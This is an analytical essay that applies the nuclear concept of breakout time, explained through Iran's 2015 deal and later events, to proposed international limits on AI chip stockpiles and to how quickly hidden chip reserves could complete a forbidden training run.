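# Breakout Time and Hidden Reserves under Limits on AI Chip Stockpiles

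## What a ceiling on AI chips would limit

A ceiling on AI chips is a limit that states agree to place on how much specialised AI hardware a country or company may hold. No such ceiling is in force. People who fear that developers will soon build AI systems nobody can control have proposed agreements that come close to one, partly because inspectors can count chips but not algorithms. Any such agreement has to account for the possibility that a party signs it and hides some of its chips. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar worry about uranium. They measured the risk by breakout time, which is how long a party would need, after deciding to cheat, to reach what the agreement forbids. Applying that measure to chips requires knowing what the chips do and how many exist.

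### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip is a processor built to do a vast number of simple calculations at once, which make up most of the work of training and running an AI model. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Google designs its own line, the TPU, while Amazon has Trainium and Huawei has Ascend. The H100 cost $34,000 at release, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan.

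One chip would take too long to train a large model, so developers connect thousands of them in a data center to form a cluster, a group of chips wired together closely enough to work on one job. The most important job here is the training run, in which the cluster processes a huge amount of data and repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behavior. After training, the developer still needs chips for inference, which means running the model for users, and the same chip can do either job.

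Researchers state the size of a training run as its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Four things multiply together to give it:

FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × fraction of that speed achieved × seconds of training

An H100 has a rated speed of about 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a well-run training job might achieve half that. At half speed, a thousand H100s would perform 10^24 operations (a million billion billion) in a little over three weeks, and 64 would take a year.

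Developers have relied heavily on larger training runs to get better models. The compute used to train the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to using more chips, 27% to better chips and 33% to training for longer. A limit on the number of chips would directly restrict only the first of these. A limit on total computing power would also cover better chips. Under either limit, a developer short of chips could still train for longer, or use better algorithms to build a more capable model with the same FLOP.

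A ceiling would constrain most developers immediately. Leaders at most of the major AI companies say they want more chips than they can get. Epoch AI finds that chips and the computing time to run them make up 54% to 62% of total spending at the companies whose accounts are detailed enough to show the share.

### Counting in H100-equivalents

A count of chips would be a poor basis for a treaty, because an old chip and a new one can differ in speed by a factor of ten or more. Analysts therefore convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. In Epoch AI's records, Nvidia's older A100 counts as about 0.32 H100e,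 Huawei's Ascend 910B as 0.35, and the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, as only 0.15. Using 8-bit instead of 16-bit speeds rarely changes these ratios much, because most chips run about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit.

Chips with the same H100e rating can differ in memory, bandwidth and software reliability, and Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training. It can mislead for inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running collection of findings, includes a November 2026 estimate that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. A ceiling written in H100e would restrain training more than a party's use of models it already has.

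Epoch AI estimates that the large chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were in operation. (The number of physical chips is also roughly 20 million, because weak old chips and strong new ones happen to balance out.) The stock tripled during 2025 and has kept growing. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace continues, the total would pass 50 million H100e around the end of 2026.

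Even estimates of ordinary commercial chip sales are imprecise. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's sales database span a factor of about two, and the database omits smaller chip designers and does not explicitly subtract retired chips. An inspector who started from these records would have a sizeable margin of error even if no one had hidden any chips.

The hardware is also very unevenly spread. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production records that 72% of the AI compute shipped since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI also reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, also from Epoch AI, puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. The largest data center reached 300,000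 H100e in June 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the record size has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

### Why a plain stockpile cap would not work

The most obvious design would cap each country's stock of AI chips. The trouble is that a cap high enough for ordinary use of AI would also allow a dangerous training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using computing capacity equivalent to about 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, roughly half of it to serve around a billion users. At half its rated speed, a fleet of that size could in theory perform 10^24 operations in about twenty minutes.

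Governments that wanted to rule out runs of that size by limiting chips alone would need a national cap below 64 H100e, because an operator with that many could complete such a run in a year. A cap that low would shut down nearly every AI service in the country, while a cap high enough to keep those services running would allow thousands of forbidden runs a year unless someone monitored what the chips were doing. Raising the forbidden size a hundredfold would not solve the problem. This is presumably why detailed proposals for agreements mainly limit where chips are and what they do, rather than how many a country has.

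### The MIRI draft agreement

Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, think that AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction if it were built with anything like present methods. In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress toward such AI, possibly for decades, while people keep using the AI they already have.

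The main rules limit the size of training runs. The coalition would prohibit any run above 10^24 FLOP, and it would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither approval nor monitoring. The upper limit is strict by present standards. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, two publicly released models, so new training runs of that size would be banned.

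To enforce this, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Intelligence and police agencies would search for existing chips using sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, and officials would track each new chip from the factory. No one could keep more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored facility. That limit would allow 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, 50 A100s, or a little over 100 H20s. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later do some of the monitoring.

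The FLOP thresholds help explain the number 16. At half their rated speed, 16 H100s need about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach 10^24. Both times would roughly halve in 8-bit arithmetic, which many developers now use. Someone with a small private cluster could therefore cross the lower threshold unseen and fairly quickly, but would need years to cross the upper one.

The draft's hard numerical limit on holdings applies only to unmonitored chips. A country could own a million H100e and stay within the rules, provided that all of them were in monitored buildings and did permitted work. Because there is no national quota to exceed, a government that wanted to cheat would have to keep a useful number of chips off the register.

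The thresholds also become less effective over time, because better algorithms and training data let a run of 10^24 FLOP yield a more capable model each year. Scher and colleagues accept this and add restrictions on research, to be verified through interviews and whistleblowers. These restrictions look much harder to enforce than the draft's rules on chips. The tolerable number of hidden chips depends on how well the research restrictions work, because every gain in efficiency lets the same hidden cluster train a more capable model.

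### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters around Daniel Kokotajlo, published "AI 2040: Plan A", a year-by-year scenario up to 2040 that it offers as a recommendation, not a forecast. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, describes its central arrangement. In the late 2020s the United States and China, which do not trust each other, take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and locate all the existing ones. They then move nearly all of them into licensed data centers, or "whitesites", where each side's auditors can inspect the other's sites. The monitoring equipment does not exist yet, and the essay estimates that engineers would need one or two years to get it ready.

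Inside the whitesites, companies continue to train new models and sell access to them, under a capability limit that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts and use those systems to work on making more powerful ones safe. Total computing power grows enormously, to the point where the American government pays its citizens a dividend pegged to it. The plan therefore has nearly the opposite effect on chip stocks from a stockpile cap, though it does take away the freedom to hold chips privately, out of the other side's sight.

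The forecasters estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country that trained a military AI on the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. They give this as one reason to finish the plan's work within a decade or two. The other reasons they give are that arms control agreements tend not to last and that chips keep improving. A job that takes a city-sized data center today may someday run on a few scattered machines that no inspector would notice.

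Much depends on the 98.5% figure. *Introducing Plan A* describes finding the existing chips as only slightly harder than controlling new ones. That seems optimistic, given Epoch AI's estimate that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. Even the remaining 1.5% of the 20 million H100e sold by that date would be 300,000 H100e, as much as the largest data center in the world had in June 2025.

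### Where things stand

No government has adopted either plan. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and Plan A relies on an imagined, unusually wise American president to get its agreement signed. Since October 2022 the United States has broadly controlled the export of advanced AI chips to China. It tightened the rules in 2023, extended them to the H20 in April 2025 and loosened them in part later that year, as Epoch AI recounts. These controls restrict what Chinese buyers can obtain from abroad, but they don't limit how many chips China may make or how many an American company may own. Several governments also place duties on developers who train models above a set amount of compute, but developers who meet those duties can keep training and buy as many chips as they like.

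Both plans would leave some chips unmonitored. The MIRI team would deliberately leave small clusters alone, and the AI Futures Project expects that a determined government would manage to hide some of its chips. How soon would hidden chips matter?

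## How breakout time was calculated for Iran

For Iran, breakout time meant the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Under the nuclear deal of July 2015, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. Before the deal, most estimates of breakout time were two to three months. In Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?*, a former US nuclear security official explains that American negotiators had instructions to lengthen this to a year and keep it there for a decade or more.

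### Enrichment and separative work

About 0.7% of natural uranium is U-235, the isotope that fuels a nuclear explosion. Nearly all the rest is U-238. Power plants typically need uranium with 3 to 5% U-235, and weapons need about 90%. Iran raises the share of U-235, a process called enrichment, with gas centrifuges, which spin a uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier U-238 drifts outward. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so engineers pipe many together in a cascade. Iran's cascades had 164 or 174 machines each (Glaser, Mian and colleagues, 2014, *Agreeing on Limits for Iran's Centrifuge Program*). The machines that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, much as the AI chips that run models for users can also train a forbidden model.

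Analysts measure the effort in separative work units, or SWU. Suppose a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of enriched product and W kilograms of waste, and write x for the share of U-235 in each. Neither uranium nor U-235 disappears along the way, which gives two equations:

F = P + W

x(F) × F = x(P) × P + x(W) × W

The work required is then:

SWU = P × V(x(P)) + W × V(x(W)) − F × V(x(F)), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

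Producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% U-235 requires about 248 kilograms of natural uranium and 181 SWU, if the waste still contains 0.35% U-235.

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early. About 7 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are U-235. Enriching it to 3.67%, the level used in reactor fuel, removes about 800 of the other atoms, leaving the 7 in a total of roughly 190. At 20% the total is 35, and at 90% it is about 8. A country with a large stock of reactor fuel has therefore done most of the work for a bomb without breaking any rule. The physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser call low-enriched uranium "stored enrichment work", as quoted in a critique of the Iran talks from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2015).

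### How much uranium counts as one bomb

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, defines a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium as an amount containing 25 kg of U-235. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% U-235, so this takes 27.8 kg of uranium (25 ÷ 0.9), or about 27 kg if the enrichment is 93%. That is why some authors write 25 kg and others write 27 or 28. In gas form, with the fluorine included, the same material weighs about 40 kg, according to *Uranium*, a chapter of a guide to the deal from Harvard's Belfer Center. Some analysts instead count 25 kg of 90% uranium, which contains a tenth less U-235.

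The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, including an allowance for losses in manufacturing. People often mistake this for the least that a bomb requires, as Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The agency uses the figure to decide how often to inspect. Halving it would mean inspecting about twice as often, and Moore thinks the agency's chronic shortage of money makes any change politically difficult.

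Some experts think the figure is far too high. NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an earlier proposal to cut it to about an eighth for plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* assumes a finished core of 16 kg, the amount in an Iraqi design from the 1980s, and cites experts who believe a moderately skilled team could make one with 7 kg. Separative work rises in proportion to the amount of material, so a 7 kg core would cut the Wisconsin Project's breakout times by more than half. Any breakout estimate depends on how much material is assumed to be enough for a weapon.

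### The sum for the 2015 deal

At 181 SWU per kilogram, 27.8 kg of weapons-grade uranium requires about 5,000 SWU. This is also the figure that Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, used in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, written while the talks were still under way. Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, is a poor machine that descends from a Dutch pilot design by way of Pakistan. By Heinonen's account it delivered between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. The deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060 of them:

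5,060 centrifuges × 1 SWU per year = 5,060 SWU per year

5,000 SWU ÷ 5,060 SWU per year ≈ 1 year

At 0.75 SWU per machine, the answer would be nearly 16 months.

That is the time starting from natural uranium. Starting from low-enriched uranium is much faster. The Wisconsin Project worked out both cases for several numbers of centrifuges, assuming 0.79 SWU per machine and, because of its smaller bomb, only about 4,000 SWU in total. Its times to one bomb's worth of material were:

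| IR-1 centrifuges in use | From natural uranium | From ample low-enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 (running in October 2015) | 6.8 months | 1.6 months |
| 6,104 (the most the deal let Iran install) | 10 months | 2.4 months |
| 5,060 (the most it could use for enrichment) | 12 months | 2.9 months |

In November 2015 Iran had over eight tonnes of low-enriched uranium gas, enough for about seven bombs after further enrichment. If the deal had cut the centrifuges to 5,060 but left this stock in place, the breakout time would have risen only from 1.6 to 2.9 months. Removing the entire stock but leaving 9,000 centrifuges running would have raised it to 6.8 months, so reaching a year required cutting both the stock and the centrifuges.

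The deal let Iran keep 300 kg of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67%, about a quarter of what one bomb requires, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA*. *Coming Up Short*, a 2026 blog post, uses a deliberately crude model to show the effect of this remaining stock. A bomb takes about 1,000 kg of 3.67% uranium, so Iran would start 700 kg short. Each kilogram takes 4.7 SWU to make, and 5,000 centrifuges at 1 SWU a year each would make about 89 kg in the first month. If Iran also installed 340 more centrifuges every month, it would have its 1,000 kg by the end of the seventh month. Enriching it to 90% would take another 1,000 SWU, or just under two months, for a total of about nine months.

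The official estimate for the same limits was twelve months. *Coming Up Short* attributes most of the difference, somewhat loosely, to the time Iran would need to re-pipe its cascades for higher enrichment. *Uranium* also points out that the official figure relied on the IR-1's observed performance, which was several times lower than its theoretical capacity. Other analysts got shorter times. Heinonen calculated seven to eight months for 6,500 centrifuges and 500 kg of low-enriched uranium, and said he would like to know what assumptions the US government had used. A Washington Institute analysis cites an unclassified American rule of thumb that 5,000 IR-1s need only about six months. Twelve months was a reasonable estimate, but several of those months depended on assumptions that outsiders could not check.

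Before the deal, Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, about 10,200 of which were enriching uranium, and it held nearly 12 tonnes of enriched uranium in various forms. The deal required Iran to store the surplus centrifuges and their piping under IAEA seals and to ship out or dilute almost all of the uranium. The limit on the uranium stock was to last 15 years, but the limit of 5,060 centrifuges was to last only ten. After year ten, Iran could bring in better centrifuges. The Arms Control Association expected the breakout time to stay above a year through year 13, whereas *Uranium* projects that it would fall from year 11. Some contributors to the Belfer guide thought it would be back to two or three months by year 15, and others thought it would be a few weeks.

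### What the number leaves out

After producing enough uranium for a bomb, Iran would still have to turn the uranium gas into metal, shape the core, combine it with explosives and fit the result to a missile. It could do much of this in small workshops that would be harder to find than an enrichment plant. Estimates of the extra time vary widely. A Washington Institute analysis from before the deal allowed a month or two for a simple device. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) cites estimates of about a year from former US officials and about two years from a leaked Israeli assessment.

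A government that intended to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons would also probably not stop at one. Iran has never tested a bomb, and testing its only one would reveal its intentions and leave it with nothing to deter an attack. Without a test, it would be relying on an unproven device. FPRI therefore distinguishes nominal breakout time from effective breakout time, which is the time needed to produce enough material to be reasonably sure of ending up with a usable weapon. That might mean two or three bombs' worth, and so two or three times as much enrichment.

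The calculation also assumes that everything runs smoothly. Iran had never produced weapons-grade uranium, and *Uranium* notes that Iran could not be confident in its own estimate of its breakout time. But the real time could be shorter than the estimate if Iran got more out of its IR-1s, let its stock grow past 300 kg or reinstalled the centrifuges in storage. Some outside experts thought that steps like these could shorten the estimated year by a few months or more.

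### Overt breakout and sneak-out

All these estimates describe an overt breakout, in which Iran would use its declared plants and uranium. (A Council on Foreign Relations working paper uses "breakout" more broadly, for any attempt to build a bomb in defiance of international limits.) Inspectors visited the declared plants daily under the deal, and Heinonen thought they would notice an undisguised violation within about two weeks. Confirming a disguised one from environmental samples would take at least three months.

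In a sneak-out, Iran would use plants or material that it had never declared. It might build a separate supply chain starting at the mine, or divert low-enriched uranium from a known plant to a small secret one for the last stage of enrichment, which requires far fewer centrifuges. American intelligence agencies judged a sneak-out more likely than an overt breakout, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*. Iran's record made this plausible, since the world learned of its underground plant at Fordow only in 2009.

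The published breakout times don't apply well to secret sites because they assume that Iran would use every centrifuge and every kilogram of uranium it had. An effort confined to secret sites would take much longer, but it can still succeed if nobody notices it. A secret plant that takes three years leaves no warning if it is discovered only when the uranium is ready, whereas an overt breakout that takes a year and is discovered after two weeks leaves more than eleven months.

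The negotiators addressed sneak-out mainly through inspection. Inspectors were to monitor uranium mines and mills for 25 years and centrifuge production for 20, so Iran would have had to duplicate the whole chain in secret, including parts it could only buy abroad. This approach depends on knowing what existed at the start. Heinonen wanted the IAEA to count and locate every centrifuge in the country as a baseline, and according to FPRI he thought Iran might have thousands of advanced machines, or parts for them, outside its declared plants.

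Heinonen also describes a "creep-out", in which a party exceeds a limit slowly, with an excuse each time. Under the interim agreement of 2013, Iran was supposed to keep its low-enriched uranium gas below 7.5 tonnes, but it never quite did. FPRI argues that limits on a stock are especially vulnerable to this. A running plant keeps adding to the stock, so its owner has to dispose of the surplus continuously to stay within the limit, and a faked accident or a late shipment is enough to exceed it. To exceed a limit on centrifuges, Iran would have to install new machines, which is much harder to excuse. A limit on AI chip stockpiles would have the same weakness in any country whose factories kept making chips.

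### Whether breakout time is a good yardstick

Breakout time is useful because it puts very different limits on one scale. The former official in Defense One compares the number of centrifuges, the size of the stock and its enrichment level to sliders. If Iran insists on more centrifuges, the other side can demand a smaller stock to keep the breakout time the same. Without a common measure, it would be hard to say whether removing 100 kg of uranium would offset adding 1,000 centrifuges. The measure also connects the limits to their purpose, which is to leave time for a response. The nuclear analyst David Albright argued that with only a few weeks, military action would be the only response available.

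FPRI disputes the value of extra time, arguing that Iran's leaders would be unlikely to change their minds halfway through a sprint to a bomb and that the prospect of an immediate attack might deter them better than a year of diplomacy would. It also argues that the location of the centrifuges matters more than the total breakout time. Aircraft could destroy the main plant at Natanz, but Fordow is deep enough that it might survive, so a slow breakout there might succeed even if a fast one at Natanz would fail. FPRI quotes Gary Samore, President Obama's former arms control coordinator, as saying that the administration needed the one-year figure to sell a deal to Congress and to allies.

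FPRI published this in February 2015, before the final terms were set. One of its objections was that Iran would only have to disable its surplus centrifuges and put them in monitored storage, when dismantling them would have been safer. Another was that turning gas into an oxide, one proposed way to limit the stock, could be reversed within months. The final deal did put the machines into storage, but under seals that alert the IAEA to tampering, and it counted oxide toward the 300 kg limit. The objection about undeclared centrifuges is harder to answer, because the calculated breakout time will be wrong if the number of centrifuges is wrong.

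The Arms Control Association, which supported the deal, makes a different criticism, that breakout time measures what a country could do and not what it intends to do. Once a government treats the number as a countdown, a falling estimate becomes an argument for a military strike, even if nobody has decided to build a bomb. This seems right, but it is mostly a criticism of how politicians use the number. Breakout time works fairly well for comparing two proposed agreements. It is a poor forecast of when a bomb will appear, and it is close to useless when a party has large hidden stocks, unless someone estimates those stocks separately.

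### The estimate since 2018

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then began breaking them step by step in May 2019, usually notifying the IAEA beforehand. By June 2020 it had 1,088 kg of low-enriched uranium, and estimates of its breakout time had fallen from twelve months to between three and six months. It also brought back two advanced centrifuge models, the IR-2m and the IR-4. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* estimates that these centrifuges each deliver 3 to 5 SWU a year. Even then, the US State Department assessed that Iran was not working on a weapon.

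After that Iran enriched much further, and on the eve of the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. Goldston (2026), in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, calculates from IAEA reports that producing it had taken about 55,330 SWU. Enriching all of it to 90% would take only another 564 SWU, so Iran had done 99% of the work. A single cascade of 175 newer IR-6 centrifuges could produce a bomb's worth from this stockpile every 25 days, whereas the 2015 limits were meant to ensure that 5,060 centrifuges would need a year. The IAEA had been unable to monitor centrifuge manufacturing since February 2021, and Goldston considers it credible that Iran has at least one such cascade hidden.

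The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Since then, most public estimates have been of the time Iran would need to build a finished weapon, which is longer than breakout time. American intelligence put that time at three to six months before the strikes and nine months to a year afterward, according to sources in Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. A second war began on February 28, 2026. Two months later the estimate was unchanged, partly because the attacks had concentrated on conventional military targets and partly because the uranium enriched to 60% was still unaccounted for.

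In March 2026 Iran's foreign minister said that he had offered to dilute this uranium. American and Iranian negotiators also discussed a "zero-zero" deal, under which Iran would have no enriched uranium and do no enrichment for some period. *Coming Up Short* estimates that breakout would then take only six or seven months, less than under the 2015 deal, even though the limits would be stricter. This is because Iran was installing about six cascades a month in 2025, compared with two a month in the model of the 2015 deal, and each new centrifuge could do the work of about six old ones. The estimate assumes that Iran still has the centrifuges, or the factories to make them, and few outsiders can know whether it does after two rounds of bombing. A chip agreement would have the same problem, because even a limit of zero would do little to delay a party that could rebuild its stock quickly.

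No deal followed. Iran had declared the 2015 agreement over in October 2025, after UN sanctions returned, and now refuses to send any enriched uranium abroad, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026). The United States still demands that Iran remove or dilute the whole stock. The two sides were still exchanging fire in the Gulf in November 2026, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

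A restricted IAEA report of November 13 lists what inspectors can no longer verify. They do not know the location or condition of the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or of another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Iran declared a further enrichment plant at Isfahan in June 2025, but the inspectors do not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026). The formula for breakout time still works, but anyone who uses it for Iran today has to guess the size of the stock and the number of centrifuges.

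## A breakout calculation for AI chips

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, defines breakout time for AI as the time an actor would need to carry out a particular prohibited activity, and lists the length of that time among its open questions. The concept carries over fairly easily from Iran's nuclear program, but someone still has to choose which prohibited activity to use in the calculation.

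### What counts as breaking out

Measuring breakout time to the point where a country exceeds its chip ceiling would not show how much the cheating matters. Suppose a country may hold a million H100e, declares exactly a million and keeps another 100,000 undeclared in a warehouse. It is in breach on the first day of the agreement, so its breakout time is zero. It would also be zero with 100 extra chips or ten million. Iran was far over its uranium limit in June 2020, yet analysts still put its breakout time at several months, because they were measuring the time needed to produce enough material for one bomb.

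Each year, a fixed number of chips also covers less of what is needed to train a leading model. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 graphics processors and cites expert estimates that a single leading model could take millions of chips by 2030.

The end point therefore has to be something that a party can do with its chips. It helps to distinguish three periods. The first ends when the party exceeds the permitted count, which has already happened for anyone with a hidden reserve. The second ends when the hidden chips form a working cluster, with power, cooling, networking and software. The third and longest ends when that cluster finishes a training run that the agreement forbids.

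Breakout time in the Iranian sense is the time to a finished training run, because a cluster that has trained nothing is like a hall of centrifuges that has not yet enriched any uranium. The time to a working cluster still matters, both because construction might reveal the project and because the owner of a finished cluster can start any run it likes.

People who write about AI agreements also tend to define a violation by the training run. The test case in a War on the Rocks article is a deal between the United States and China that would ban any run above a set amount of computation unless the country declared it in advance and accepted monitoring.

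### From chips to days

The time to a finished run comes from the formula for training compute, turned around:

breakout time = assembly time + target FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × utilization)

Utilization, the fraction of rated speed that chips achieve, is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Assembly time is the time between the decision to cheat and the start of the run. It could be many months, or zero if the party built its secret cluster before it signed.

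For speed, take the H100's 990 trillion operations a second, as MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* does. For utilization, assume 40%. For the target, take 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which was Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a training run as of September 2025. A reserve of 100,000 H100e then gives:

100,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 = 3.96 × 10^19 operations per second

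5 × 10^26 ÷ (3.96 × 10^19) ≈ 12.6 million seconds ≈ 146 days

With 500,000 H100e the run would take about 29 days, and with 1.5 million about 10. All three figures leave out assembly.

Reserves of this size are plausible. Epoch AI's median estimate for the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100e. That is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly what the American developer xAI had at the time. A single cluster of that size would reach the target in 22 days. But the smuggled chips presumably belong to many buyers, and a government would have to collect them before it could use them for one secret run.

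The answer depends a good deal on utilization. These are the days needed for 5 × 10^26 FLOP, again before assembly:

| Hidden reserve (H100e) | 20% utilization | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 292 | 195 | 146 | 117 |
| 500,000 | 58 | 39 | 29 | 23 |
| 1,500,000 | 19 | 13 | 10 | 8 |

A covert project might well fall toward the left of the table, especially if it had to spread its chips over several sites. But the table assumes 16-bit arithmetic. Scher and colleagues' cost estimates for training runs assume 50% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 is about twice as fast. On those assumptions, 100,000 H100e would finish in 58 days instead of 146. Inspectors who knew the exact size of a hidden reserve could still misjudge the run's length by a factor of two or three because they did not know how good the project's engineers were.

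Breakout time depends almost entirely on the number of chips if a party has already built its cluster, but much less so if the party starts with chips in boxes. If assembly took 180 days, 100,000 H100e would need 326 days in total and 1.5 million would need 190, so fifteen times as many chips would cut the total by less than half. A very large reserve of boxed chips may therefore be little more useful than a moderately large one, especially since a larger reserve would probably take longer to assemble.

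The formula also treats the number of chips as fixed, though a country with its own factories could add more during the run. And it assumes that fifteen times as many chips always make training fifteen times faster. In practice, a model learns from batches of data one after another, and beyond some point larger batches stop helping, so the ten-day figure is best taken as a lower bound.

### How long a cheater would wait

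At the other extreme, a reserve of 10,000 H100e would need four years for the same run. Whether anyone would bother depends on how fast the rest of the field is moving. A developer that wants the best possible model by a certain date can start now, or wait for better chips and algorithms and train for a shorter time. If the inputs together improve by a factor of g each year, a run that lasts T years and ends on a fixed date is worth:

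T × g^(−T)

This is largest when T = 1 ÷ ln(g). A longer run would lock in chips and methods that are too old by the time it ends.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) uses an Epoch AI model of this kind to estimate a practical time limit on covert runs. At the paper's current growth rates for chips, algorithms and spending, g is about 14 and the limit is about four and a half months. Under an agreement that slowed all three, the paper puts the limit at 740 days.

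A party needs about 107,000 H100e to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP within four and a half months, but only about 20,000 to reach it within 740 days. An agreement that slows AI down therefore makes much smaller hidden reserves worth having, because their owner has more time to use them. The paper acknowledges that slower progress gives evaders a reason to take longer, and calls its long time limit potentially generous to them.

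### Breaking out with declared chips

The formula also applies to declared chips. A country might keep a million H100e in monitored data centers, where it is allowed only to run existing models for users. Inspectors would need a way to check that it was doing nothing else, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods points out. The clusters are already working, so assembly takes no time. If the country expelled the inspectors and used every chip for a single training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it could finish in about 15 days.

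This makes the permitted stock more dangerous in an overt breakout than most hidden reserves would be. With 100,000 hidden chips, the same country would need about ten times as long, plus time for assembly. It would choose the hidden chips only if it expected to go unnoticed, much as Iran would have had to accept a slower route in exchange for secrecy. A ceiling on declared chips therefore has some use even when inspectors watch all of them, because it limits how fast the country could break out after expelling the inspectors.

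### The search for an AI significant quantity

Calculations of Iran's breakout time used an agreed endpoint, the IAEA's significant quantity, but AI has no equivalent. Scher and colleagues write that "nobody knows" what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, so they set their threshold low.

The breakout calculation could use their limit of 10^24 FLOP as its target. A hidden reserve of 100,000 H100e would reach it in about seven hours, and 10,000 would take just under three days. With a target of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the larger reserve would need 146 days. If the largest training runs have kept growing about fourfold a year since September 2025, matching them in September 2026 would take 2 × 10^27 FLOP, or 19 months on the same 100,000 chips. Critics of the IAEA want to cut its figure to an eighth, whereas these possible AI targets differ by a factor of up to 2,000.

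An inspector can at least check a limit set in FLOP. Someone who knows how many chips a site has and how long they ran can calculate the most computation they could have done. The inspector can't calculate how capable the resulting model is, though. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls training compute only a high-level proxy for a model's capabilities and says that thresholds would have to change as algorithms and hardware improve.

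Another approach is to ask developers what they need. In 2026 Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese company DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could give him only 16,000. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports the leaked remarks. Liang has direct experience, and his figure is of the same order of magnitude as the reserves in the examples above. But a chip count is incomplete without the length of time the chips would run, and a company may need far more or far fewer chips to keep up with its competitors than it would need to train a dangerous model.

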